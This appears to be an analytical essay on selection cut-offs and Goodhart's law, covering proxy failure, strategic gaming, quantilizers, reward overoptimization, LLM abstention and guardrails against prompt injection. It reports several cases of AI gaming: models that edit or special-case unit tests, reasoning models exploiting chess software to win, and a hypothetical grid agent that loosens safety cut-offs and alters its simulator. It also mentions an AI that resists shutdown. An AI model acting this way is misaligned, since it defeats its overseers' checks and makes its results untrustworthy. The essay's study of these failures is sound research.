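A cut-off favours lucky scores even when nobody tries to influence them. Suppose a company tests job applicants and hires everyone who scores 2 or more. Each score is the applicant's true ability plus the test's error. Ability and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The company hires about 7.9% of applicants. Their average score is 2.64, but their average ability is 1.32.

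The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the cut-off is √2, or 1.41, standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, the values more than z standard deviations above the mean are on average φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) standard deviations above it, where φ(z) is the height of the standard curve at z and 1 − Φ(z) is the area to its right. For this cut-off, the average is 0.1468/0.0786, or 1.87, standard deviations. Multiplying by √2 puts the average passing score 2.64 above the mean. Ability and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that amount.

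About one in 25 people hired has below-average ability. The score's correlation with ability is also weaker among those hired (0.37) than among all applicants (0.71). Raising the cut-off to 4 lowers the correlation to 0.27 but raises the average ability of those hired to 2.21. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* calls this pattern benign and proves that, with normal distributions, the correlation shrinks towards zero as the cut-off rises, whatever the relationship between ability and error.

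A company that knows how noisy its test is can allow for the loss. If ability has variance a, error has variance b and their covariance is c, each extra point of score corresponds on average to (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) extra points of ability. This ratio is 0.5 in the example, and would be 0.8 if c were zero and b were a quarter of a.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant call the loss in the hiring example regressional and describe three other ways a proxy can stop tracking its target.

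In the extremal kind, selection reaches cases unlike those in which the link between the proxy and the goal was established. A lender might find that customers with more credit cards repay more reliably. If it then accepts only applicants with at least 20 cards, it may end up lending to people who borrow on one card to pay off another. Sometimes the measuring instrument fails at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low above their design limit. If a bridge closes at a reading of 40 metres per second but its gauge never reads above 35, the bridge will stay open in a hurricane.

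The causal kind comes from the owner's actions. A head teacher who wants more pupils to reach the pass mark can add five marks to every paper, and more will pass without learning anything new. Coaching pupils in exam technique, a less blatant method, may raise their marks in two subjects at once, but it also makes a mark in one subject a worse guide to the other, because the pupils no longer differ in technique. This can happen even if the head teacher fully understands how marks relate to learning.

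In the adversarial kind, someone with different goals exploits the rule, like the benefit fraudsters who learned which answers to change. This can be done without altering any individual case. A loan broker who earns most from risky borrowers, and knows that a lender accepts scores of 600 or more, can send it the risky borrowers who happen to score that high. A reward can also create the behaviour, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly a legend.

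The remedy depends on the kind of failure. A less noisy test would help the hiring company, but the broker would still look for whatever errors remained.

### Why effort gathers at the line

A pass-or-fail rule concentrates effort among people just below the cut-off. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 600. Approval is worth £205 to an applicant, and each extra point costs £10 to obtain without making repayment any likelier. Applicants who are up to 20 points short will pay to reach 600. Someone on 560 won't, because the points would cost more than approval is worth, and someone on 640 already qualifies. If the lender instead cut its interest rate slightly for each extra point, all of them would have a reason to raise their scores.

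If 100 applicants would naturally get each score, 2,100 will now score exactly 600, and 2,000 of them belong below the cut-off. Nobody will score between 580 and 599. The lender can look for this pattern in its records, though a cluster just above the cut-off doesn't show whether people cheated or really improved.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2016) named this problem and studies how to choose a rule when people will pay to change what it measures. In the example, the lender could raise its cut-off to 620, so that passing would not be worth the cost for anyone whose natural score is below 600. But applicants with natural scores from 600 to 619 would have to spend up to £200 on an approval they deserved anyway. This solution also depends on everyone facing the same costs. If richer applicants can buy a point for £5, they can pass with a natural score of about 580 or more, while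 poorer applicants need 600.

The lender's applicants could change only their scores. Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, study people who can also change the behaviour that the score is meant to detect. A person decides whether to comply with some requirement, compliance tends to raise the score, and the owner announces the rule in advance. If a favourable decision is worth r, people comply when it costs them no more than

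r × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

The difference in brackets is Youden's J. In this model, the most people comply when the cut-off maximises J, because compliance then has the greatest effect on the decision.

Maximising accuracy can reduce compliance. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, 16% of people would comply without any incentive. The most accurate rule that rewards high scores gets 91% to comply and is right 85% of the time. A rule that rewards only very low scores gets only 7% to comply but is right 87% of the time. This rule is more accurate because it discourages nearly everyone from complying, so refusing nearly everyone is usually correct. By their formulas, the cut-off that maximises J would get 98% to comply but would be right only 69% of the time.

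Penn and Patty prove that some owners never have a reason to use the backward rule, such as an owner who wants to approve people only when the chance that they complied is above a set level. A benefits office or lender should therefore decide whether it wants correct decisions or good behaviour before it picks a measure to maximise.

The best rule can also have two cut-offs. This happens when people can cheat, which improves their scores without real compliance and costs less. Penn and Patty prove that the best rule then has either one cut-off or two, provided that the scores of compliers, cheats and everyone else follow distributions from a family that includes the normal. Their two examples are:

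| Rule | Accuracy | People who comply | People who cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A: approve scores of 1.11 or more | 61% | 65% | 35% |
| Example A: refuse only scores between −0.04 and 1.28 | 62% | 63% | 21% |
| Example B: approve scores of −1.5 or less | 87% | 6.5% | about 0% |
| Example B: approve only scores between 0.85 and 1.08 | 88% | 6.5% | 18% |

In example A, the band works by approving some people with very low scores. This makes doing nothing more attractive, so fewer people cheat, and the scores of the remaining groups are easier to tell apart. In example B, the band encourages cheating, but the rule still does better because it approves a few more compliers and fewer people with very low scores.

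The result is mainly useful as a warning that, once people respond to the rule, someone with a higher score may not deserve a better decision. The gain in accuracy is only about one percentage point in each example, and Penn and Patty have not proved that these are the best possible bands. The owner also has to know how burdensome compliance and cheating are for people. A lender that refused an applicant with a score of 1 and approved one with a score of −1 would struggle to justify its decisions to either applicant. Penn and Patty mention a more familiar alternative, an ordinary cut-off followed by a lottery for scarce places, which can also deter cheating but is less efficient.

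### Whether an optimiser stops at the line

Applicants in the lending example stop at 600 because they know exactly what they will score. Telling an AI system to reach a level, instead of getting as much as possible, might restrain it in the same way. But the system can rarely be certain that it has reached the level, so it can still gain by making success more likely.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* has an example that can be adapted to show the problem. In it, happiness, x, and beauty, y, matter equally. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to combinations where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The highest possible total is about 6.64, with equal amounts of each. An agent that maximises only happiness reduces beauty to zero, for a total of about 4.25.

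Now suppose the agent only has to get a happiness reading of at least 3.5, but the reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.25. Even if the agent leaves as much beauty as it can, the results are:

| True happiness | Chance of passing | Most beauty possible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 50% | 3.12 | 6.62 |
| 3.75 | 84% | 2.71 | 6.46 |
| 4.00 | 97.7% | 2.00 | 6.00 |
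| 4.25 | 99.9% | 0.00 | 4.25 |

An agent that maximises its chance of passing chooses the last row, the same outcome that the agent told to maximise happiness reached. Gaining the last two percentage points of certainty removes all the remaining beauty. The owner could tell the agent to settle for a 97% chance, but the agent has to estimate that chance, and it might then use more resources to check its estimate.

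The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting an option that is good enough. An agent that takes the first acceptable option it finds stops searching there, so its behaviour depends on the order in which it finds options. It has no reason to avoid an extreme option that passes. If tampering with the happiness gauge is the first plan it finds that gives a reading of 3.5, it will tamper with the gauge.

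Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful design in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as those a human might take. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its original probability. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So if actions drawn from the base distribution cause an expected harm of C, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most C/q, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

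Suppose one in 1,000 job applicants has faked an enormous score. A company that hires the highest scorer out of 1,000 applicants will hire a faker about 63% of the time, which is the chance that the group contains one. A company that picks at random from the top 7.9% will hire one at most 0.1%/0.079, or about 1.3%, of the time. But when nobody fakes a score, the random pick is less able on average, with an ability of 1.32 compared with about 2.29 for the top scorer out of 1,000.

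The bound limits risk only relative to the base distribution. Multiplying that risk by 1/q may be too much if ordinary actions are already dangerous, or if some harm is so severe that even a small chance is unacceptable. The bound also weakens over repeated choices. Two successive steps with a q of 1% each could make a harmful sequence up to 10,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

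Language models don't reliably stop at a target. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested models in long-running text simulations, some of which required them to keep a quantity at a target level. The models often did well at first, then began pushing the quantity ever higher or pursuing one goal while neglecting another. Some runs succeeded to the end, so the models could evidently follow the instructions. Developers have since replaced those models with more capable ones, so the experiments are better evidence that this failure is possible than that current systems share it.

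*SimulCost* (2026) found a similar problem in physics. It tests language models that choose settings for simulations, and it counts the computation used by every attempt. A simulation has converged when finer settings hardly change its answer, so convergence is a natural place to stop. Experts who read the logs found that some models converged early but kept looking for the best solution, although the instructions said that every attempt added to the total computation. Others treated convergence as the only test of success, so they stopped at once and missed settings that needed less computation or signs that something was wrong with the physics.

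### How far a proxy can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when optimisation continues in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one large "gold" model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its ratings. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gold score followed the formula

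d(α − βd),

where d measures how far optimisation had moved the answers from the original ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The peak is at α/2β. Finding it took a gold model that could score every answer, which developers don't have for the things they really care about.

Karwowski and colleagues proposed a stopping rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The developer sets an upper limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can differ, and training stops as soon as the true reward could begin to fall, given that limit. If the limit is correct, the rule prevents the fall, but it can stop training long before the true reward peaks. Later research has concentrated on whether anyone could know enough about the difference to stop at the right point.

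Whether a higher cut-off helps depends partly on how common extreme errors are. In the hiring example, a higher cut-off kept raising average ability because very large errors are rare in a normal distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* also gives an example where very large errors are much more common and tend to occur when the target is low. In that example, as the cut-off m rises, the average target among the cases above it falls roughly in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means that extreme errors are rarer. Doubling the cut-off divides the average target by about four if b is 3, and by about eight if b is 4.

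Rarer errors make the result worse here because the errors and the target are linked. If b is larger, an error of a given size is a stronger sign that the target is low. When errors and the target are independent, the usual finding is that more frequent extreme errors do more damage. The frequency of large errors is therefore not enough to predict the effect of stricter selection.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation will start to make things worse. They reason that developers can't write down everything they want, so the training objective is only a proxy. The trained model doesn't fully satisfy even that objective, because it can represent only some solutions, learns from limited data and stops training before it finds the best one. Developers therefore don't know how far the result is from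 what they want, or how often that gap becomes extreme. They conclude that a regime in which further optimisation makes things worse is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that developers need to limit optimisation.

The claim about prediction is persuasive, but the claim about the default is weaker. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the results they use hold only for particular families of distributions. Not knowing how the errors behave is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the harmful case likely. Maier and colleagues add that the gap can grow in any of the many respects the proxy ignores. This is a reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't establish how much to expect.

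They suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent. This has a similar difficulty, because a developer who doesn't know where the turning point is can't know whether the margin is big enough. The developer could still detect the decline as it happens, but only by measuring the target some other way during training.

Neth examines when the target must eventually fall, using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In the model, a state of the world has many valuable features, each with a lowest possible level, and resources limit what can be achieved. The proxy includes only some of these features. If an optimiser reaches the proxy's maximum, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest level, because otherwise the optimiser could reduce one of them and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy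 includes.

Optimising a proxy that neglects some features isn't always bad, because those features may matter little. Neth rejects Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for when it is bad. Their condition excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can fail in those cases too. It is also met in some cases where optimisation helps. If the world starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, maximising happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25. If it starts with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25.

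Neth's replacement is easier to check. Suppose the present state has some amount of a feature the proxy neglects, and every possible state with the least of that feature is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they are now. For example, a university department that counts only publications may do well for a time by accepting slightly less significant papers. It will end up worse off if no number of completely trivial papers could make up for losing the significance its work has now. The result doesn't show how soon the decline starts, and Neth acknowledges that it concerns only the long run.

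Neth is also sceptical of the obvious ways out. Replacing the proxy whenever it begins to fail can work in theory, but the known proof assumes that the owner can measure every feature and how much each one matters, in which case the owner would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies at once helps only if they don't all leave out the same thing. Neth thinks that stopping when things get worse is a plausible approach but points out several problems:

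- The harm may appear only after a delay.
- A natural disaster or some other outside event may have caused the decline.
- The owner may have no reliable sense of whether things are getting better or worse.
- An AI system might not let people switch it off.

These objections are strongest for targets as broad as human welfare. A company that optimises a hiring test can check after a few months how well its recruits do the job.

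Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that limiting an AI system's capability can keep a flawed proxy useful. They give the example of a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety cut-off. The agent loosens the cut-offs, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so the code still passes. Random changes would probably have done little damage, because it takes skill to get dangerous code accepted.

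Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's real preferences a proxy must contain if a highly capable agent is to pursue it safely. The minimum is

(1/p) × D,

where p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The reason for dividing by p is that naming one safe outcome is not enough. If the agent can't reach it, the proxy has to identify another, and so on. Marklund and colleagues estimate that for the coding agent this could mean millions or billions of terabytes.

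That estimate depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. In the formula, the best possible performance is 1. Suppose that pursuing an arbitrary goal scores about 0.01, including an allowance for variability, and that anything below 0.5 is catastrophic. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. The minimum becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare, p is far smaller than one in a million, or both.

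The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes that all have the same value. They argue that the minimum could stay just as large, but their argument assumes that the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none. If a group contains 1,000 outcomes and the agent has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being able to reach each, it can reach at least one 63% of the time. The factor 1/p then falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. The theorem clearly explains how a competent agent could cause a catastrophe, but how much it applies to real systems depends on assumptions that nobody has tested.

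Their result about limited capability uses an agent that balances its proxy reward against staying close to a set of harmless starting policies. A number, λ, controls how hard it optimises. They prove that if some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others, some choice of proxy and λ gives better results than those policies, however little information the designer can supply. If the proxy reward always lies between −1 and 1, this agent makes no policy more than e^(2λ) times as likely as it was at the start. A quantilizer has a similar limit of 1/q.

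This theorem is encouraging but hard to use. It shows that a suitable proxy and setting exist, but not whether a developer's own proxy is suitable or how to find λ. The improvement may also be tiny. Marklund and colleagues point out that limiting capability reduces the good a system can do, and they suggest that AI systems should keep learning what people want while they operate. Someone would still have to supply that information before optimising the proxy did serious harm.

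### Code that passes its tests

Programmers check software with unit tests, small programs that run the code and compare the results with the right answers. A common rule is to accept the code only if it passes every test. Under that rule, a model whose code passes 49 of 50 tests gains nothing, and the easiest way to pass the last one may be to write code that recognises that test and returns the expected answer. The model could also edit the test.

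How often models pass tests by taking shortcuts is usually hard to measure, because a pass can also mean that the model solved the problem. *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, avoids this difficulty by changing tests so that they contradict the written task. No correct program can pass, so every pass violates the instructions. Advanced models often passed anyway, by editing the tests, writing special cases for them or using other tricks. The rate depended heavily on how strictly the instructions told the models to follow the written task and on whether they could see or change the tests.

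As with other cut-offs, we can describe the results in terms of base rates. The impossible tasks have a base rate of zero, so the share that a model passes is its false-positive rate. False positives matter most on hard tasks. Suppose a model honestly solves 60% of a set of easy tasks and cheats on half of the rest. It passes 80% of the tasks, and three-quarters of those passes are real. If it honestly solves only 10% of a harder set and still cheats on half of the rest, it passes 55%, but only 18% of those passes are real. The pass rate is less than a third lower on the harder set, although the share of tasks solved honestly is five-sixths lower.

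Models may not exploit tests at the same rate on ordinary tasks as on impossible ones. A model that can solve a problem has less reason to look for a trick, and contradictory tests may be easier to exploit than sound ones. Some models might also treat a test as a more reliable statement of what the user wants than the written task. This is a reasonable guess in some real projects, but not when the instructions give priority to the written task.

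Similar behaviour appears outside programming. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had to beat a strong chess program. Once the models inferred that they couldn't win by legal moves, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. Evaluators have to decide whether such a pass counts, as METR, which measures what AI models can do, has also had to.

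Keeping some tests hidden from the model helps because it can't write special cases for answers it hasn't seen. But if developers keep choosing the model version that scores best on the hidden tests, they are again selecting for lucky scores, as the hiring company did.

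## Language models that score, decide and abstain at a cut-off

A language model can score a CV or an email without being trained for that task. An employer's software might have a model score each CV from 0 to 100, then reject every applicant who scores below 50. Sometimes the model applies the cut-off itself, as when a user tells it to answer a question only if it is at least 75% confident. A company can also have a second model score each action an AI agent (a system that uses tools such as email or banking software) is about to take, and block actions that score on the wrong side of a cut-off.

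These numbers need not be probabilities. When a model writes "85", it is generating text, and nothing in that process ensures that 85% of the cases it scores at 85 have the condition. In an early example, *Computer says 'no'*, Lippens (2024) had ChatGPT rate from 1 to 100 how likely it would be to invite fictitious applicants to an interview. The ratings look like percentages, but there were no real interviews to check them against. A stated confidence is also generated text. Researchers can instead ask a model whether its answer is correct and measure the probability it assigns to the word "yes", but this is the probability of a word, and the model's answers may be correct much more or less often than it suggests. Scores for an agent's actions may measure something else, such as how strongly one document influenced the agent.

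### When the same CV gets two labels

Lippens used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI replaced long ago. To test whether current models give the same CV the same score twice, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, scored 572 CVs seven times each with four models. Two of the models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, are OpenAI models that generate text. The other two, JEV and Laya, are "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of options rather than text. The researchers work at Amajor SB, an Italian company, and at Italian universities and research centres. Their paper mentions no tie to the makers of the four models.

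Each score is a weighted average of seven marks. For one of them, the model judges whether the CV shows none, fewer than half, about half, most or all of the required skills. Software converts these levels to fractions and gives required skills a weight of 30 out of 100. A score of 50 means that the CV earned half the available points, not that the applicant has a 50% chance of being suitable. If a text-generating model changes its judgement of required skills by one level, the score changes by 7.5 points, enough to take a CV from 46 to 53.5.

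The researchers labelled a CV a fit if it scored at least 50, which they describe as an uncalibrated midpoint. The results were:

| Model | Run-to-run standard deviation of a CV's score | Labels that differ from the CV's usual label | Top-five places that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 points | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 points | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.50 points | 0.7% | 2.9% |
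| Laya | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Luna's 5.6% is a share of labels, so it understates the share of applicants affected by the noise. The seven runs produced 4,004 labels, of which about 224 differed from the CV's usual label. Each CV that got both labels accounts for one to three of these, so between about 75 and 224 of the 572 applicants (13% to 39%) got both.

Ul Haq and colleagues then recalculated the flips at every whole-number cut-off from 5 to 95. Luna had the highest rate at all of them, with a peak of 6.0%. Flips were most common where many CVs had similar scores, because a label changes only if the noise carries a score across the cut-off. A CV whose average score is exactly at the cut-off lands on each side half the time. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a CV one standard deviation away crosses about 16% of the time, and one two standard deviations away crosses about 2% of the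 time. Adding up these chances for CVs on both sides gives

flip rate ≈ 0.8 × s × d,

where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the share of CVs per point of score near the cut-off. If d is 1.7%, or about ten CVs per point, the formula gives 5.6% for Luna, 1.9% for Sol and 0.7% for JEV. I.e. a single density, chosen here to match Luna, nearly reproduces the other two rates as well.

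An employer could reduce flips by averaging several runs. Averaging seven divides the standard deviation by √7, which by the formula would lower Luna's flip rate to about 2.1%. The employer could also move the cut-off to 95, where there are few CVs, but this is less sensible because it would reject almost everyone.

Consistency doesn't make a score accurate. Laya never changed a label, but on a second set of CVs, labelled for suitability, its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. The other three models were between 0.63 and 0.65. Ul Haq and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each model on this kind of data, but JEV and Luna still missed more than 40% of the suitable CVs, and Sol missed 54%.

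Noise also makes discrimination harder to detect. Luna changed 29.6% of the places in its top five even when the CVs stayed the same. When the researchers added a name or a line about gender, ethnicity or origin to a CV, Luna dropped between 24.5% and 50% of the applicants who had been in its top five. An auditor who ran the test once could mistake noise for bias or miss a real bias. JEV was consistent enough to reveal small differences. The largest was 0.37 points, between CVs that stated an African origin and those that stated a North American one.

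### Paying a model to abstain

Most tests reward a model for guessing when it is unsure, although people often want it to say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

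They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions. (Here "target" means a cut-off on the model's confidence.) A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering improves the score on average only above the stated confidence. This is the cost-ratio formula again, where the penalty is the harm from acting wrongly and the lost point is the harm from a missed chance.

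| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%, rather than above 75%.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does in real life, but they consider this impractical because the harm differs between uses and users. They argue that even a somewhat arbitrary confidence target makes grading objective if the instructions state it. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which can test a model at several targets. A hospital or bank that uses the model has to choose one target, and to do that it needs to know how much harm a wrong answer would do.

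### Do models follow a stated target?

A later paper in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), develops the proposal. One version of the scoring gives 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t produces the earlier scheme, so the best choice between answering and abstaining is the same. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that four frontier models in a case study abstained more often as t rose. But when t was 0.75 or 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains. A model scores worse than that only when the share of its answers that are correct is below t, so at 0.9 each model got more than one in ten of its answers wrong.

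Moon's own experiments show how misleading a high abstention rate can be. They used 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and short factual questions. Some prompts included the scoring rule alone, and others added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The average abstention rates were:

| Stated target | Without the extra line | With the extra line |
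|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

Adding the line greatly increased abstention, but raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect on it. Without the line, models abstained slightly less at the higher target. Someone who tested only at a target of 0.75, with the line, would see 91% abstention and might conclude that the models were following the rule. But the models would have abstained on more than half of the questions even with no stated target.

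If a model's confidence in an answer doesn't depend on the target, it should never decline a question at a low target and then answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, this happened on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the version.

One possible explanation is that the models don't know how likely they are to be right. Moon tested this by showing models their own earlier answers, stating the chance that each was correct, and asking whether to give the answer or abstain. The average score was 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the target) to 1 (following the rule exactly). Two larger models scored 0.46 and 0.31, but when they had to judge their own answers without the stated probability, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rates by only about three percentage points.

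Some models relied partly on their own judgement of the answer instead of fully accepting the stated probability, which weakens the probe. All of Moon's models are also much smaller than the leading ones, and the frontier models in the Nature paper did at least respond to the target. Moon's results are therefore better evidence about how to test a model than about how the best models behave.

Even when nobody states a cut-off, a model that abstains has an implied one, the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates this cut-off by fitting a curve to the chance of abstaining, given the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. Suppose that for questions of average difficulty the fitted chance is σ(6 − 10 × confidence), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The chance is 50% when 6 − 10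 × confidence is zero, so the implied cut-off is 60%. The curve also shows how sharply abstention falls around the cut-off. In this example, the model still abstains 27% of the time at 70% confidence.

### Moving the cut-off outside the model

An owner can ask the model only for a confidence score and let ordinary software apply the cut-off. Raising the cut-off can then never increase the number of answers, but the results depend on how accurate the scores are. The models in Moon's main experiment got 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer them all, yet they stated almost the maximum confidence nearly every time. A 75% cut-off on those scores would let through most of the wrong answers.

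Moon got better results by asking each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct, and reading the probability it assigned to the "correct" option. These probabilities also needed recalibrating on questions with known answers. After that, the software let through 46% of the answers at a cut-off of 0.5, and 71% of those were correct. At 0.75 it let through 17%, of which 82% were correct, and at 0.9 it let through 4%, of which 89% were correct. Accuracy therefore came close to or exceeded every target.

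The recalibration didn't always carry over to other questions. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied a cut-off of 0.75 to another set, which included many obscure subjects, the rule did worse than always abstaining. When the two sets were swapped, the rule abstained too often. A system's owner therefore has to validate a confidence cut-off on the kind of questions users will ask.

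Stated confidence can also be too coarse for the cut-off. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) tested other researchers' method for training models to report their confidence. The resulting model reported confidence to only one decimal place, so cut-offs of 0.81 and 0.89 would select exactly the same answers.

### Training a model to follow the target

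Developers can also train a model to follow the target directly. An earlier attempt put a random target in each prompt and applied the matching penalty, but the trained model behaved much the same at every target. He et al., most of whom work at ByteDance, attribute the failure to a step in the training method.

The method, called GRPO, generates a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. Suppose half the answers in a group are right and half wrong. At a target of 0.5, the rewards are +1 and −1. At 0.9, they are +1 and −9. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which is 0 in the first case and −4 in the second, and divides by the standard deviation, which is 1 in the first and 5 in the second. In both cases, the right answers end up with +1 and the wrong ones with −1, so the calculation removes the larger penalty. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers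 and abstentions can preserve the difference, and He and colleagues found that these were rare.

They solve this by leaving out the division, which gives ±1 at a target of 0.5 and ±5 at 0.9. Very high targets could then dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. To prevent this, they multiply all the rewards at a given target by (1 − t)^b and raise b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. This scaling doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, because it multiplies every reward at that target by the same positive number.

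This worked much better than the earlier attempt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a model with 4 billion parameters went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the highest target. He and colleagues were testing their own method, so an independent test would be useful.

Averages also hide large differences between subjects. A larger model's accuracy fell short of the targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points across all the questions, but by about 37 points on a test of obscure facts. The targets ran from 0 to 0.9, so a model that got every answer wrong would have fallen short by 45 points on average. Training with targets did improve the model's result on this test. On a score that subtracts points for wrong answers, it got −0.13, compared with −0.31 for a model trained without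 targets, which implies that it abstained on many questions it would have got wrong. But the answers it gave were rarely right, and it would have scored higher, at 0, if it had always abstained.

Moon's attempt to train a different model with a simpler method also shows that learned abstention can be fragile. At a target of 0.75, the trained model answered about 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to at least 93%, although the instruction has nothing to do with confidence. An owner who relies on a trained cut-off should therefore test it with the varied wording real users produce.

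### Acting or asking

An agent that is unsure can often ask its user. If a question costs q and a wrong action costs h, and the user's reply settles the matter, the agent should act without asking only when (1 − p)h is less than q. This means acting only when

p > 1 − q/h,

where p is the probability that the action is right. If a payment to the wrong person is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary question, the cut-off is 95%.

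Overconfidence can make this rule worse than asking every time. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 payments, states a confidence above 95% for 980 of them, and asks about the other 20. If 10% of the 980 are wrong, the 98 mistakes do as much harm as 1,960 questions, while asking about every payment would take only 1,000. If the agent's confidence were calibrated, at most about 49 of the 980 would be wrong, and the rule would do at least as well as asking every time.

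The experiments with factual questions suggest that owners should check for this problem, but the error rates from those experiments don't apply directly to agents. An agent may assign high confidence to an account number and still be wrong about whether the user wants the payment. Its confidence would also have to reflect whether it has permission to act.

### Scoring an agent's actions

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. Some guardrails try to stop this by having another model score the agent's actions. One kind removes the sources of text one at a time to estimate how much each influenced a proposed action. If outside text had much more influence than the user's request, the guardrail treats the action as a possible attack.

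But legitimate actions often depend on outside text too. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice, the agent may have to look up her account number with a banking tool. The tool then strongly influences the payment, but the user still authorised it. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 sets of cases to separate influence from permission. Within each set, they compared an authorised action when the user supplied a necessary detail, the same action when a tool supplied it, and an unauthorised alternative such as paying somebody else.

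Moving the detail from the user's request to the tool made the authorised action look more like an attack in all 24 sets, with each of the two models they used for scoring. On average, this harmless change moved the score about twice as far as switching to an unauthorised action did. The score did contain some information about attacks, since unauthorised actions looked worse on average. Ahad and colleagues therefore tried 386 cut-offs for each scoring model to see whether any would separate the two kinds of action cleanly, and none did. Two of the settings for each model illustrate the trade-off:

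| Scoring model | Cut-off | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Zero, where the user and outside text have equal influence | 62.5% | 75% |
| Llama | Strict enough to flag no authorised action | 0% | 25% |
| Gemma | Zero, where the user and outside text have equal influence | 72.9% | 91.7% |
| Gemma | Strict enough to flag no authorised action | 0% | 37.5% |

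Adjusting the cut-off can't solve this. If a permitted payment scores as more suspicious than a forbidden one, every cut-off that catches the forbidden payment also flags the permitted one. Recalibrating the score doesn't help either, because it leaves the order of the cases unchanged. The guardrail needs different information, such as whether the recipient is the person the user named. Ahad and colleagues therefore recommend checking permission separately and using influence only as evidence.

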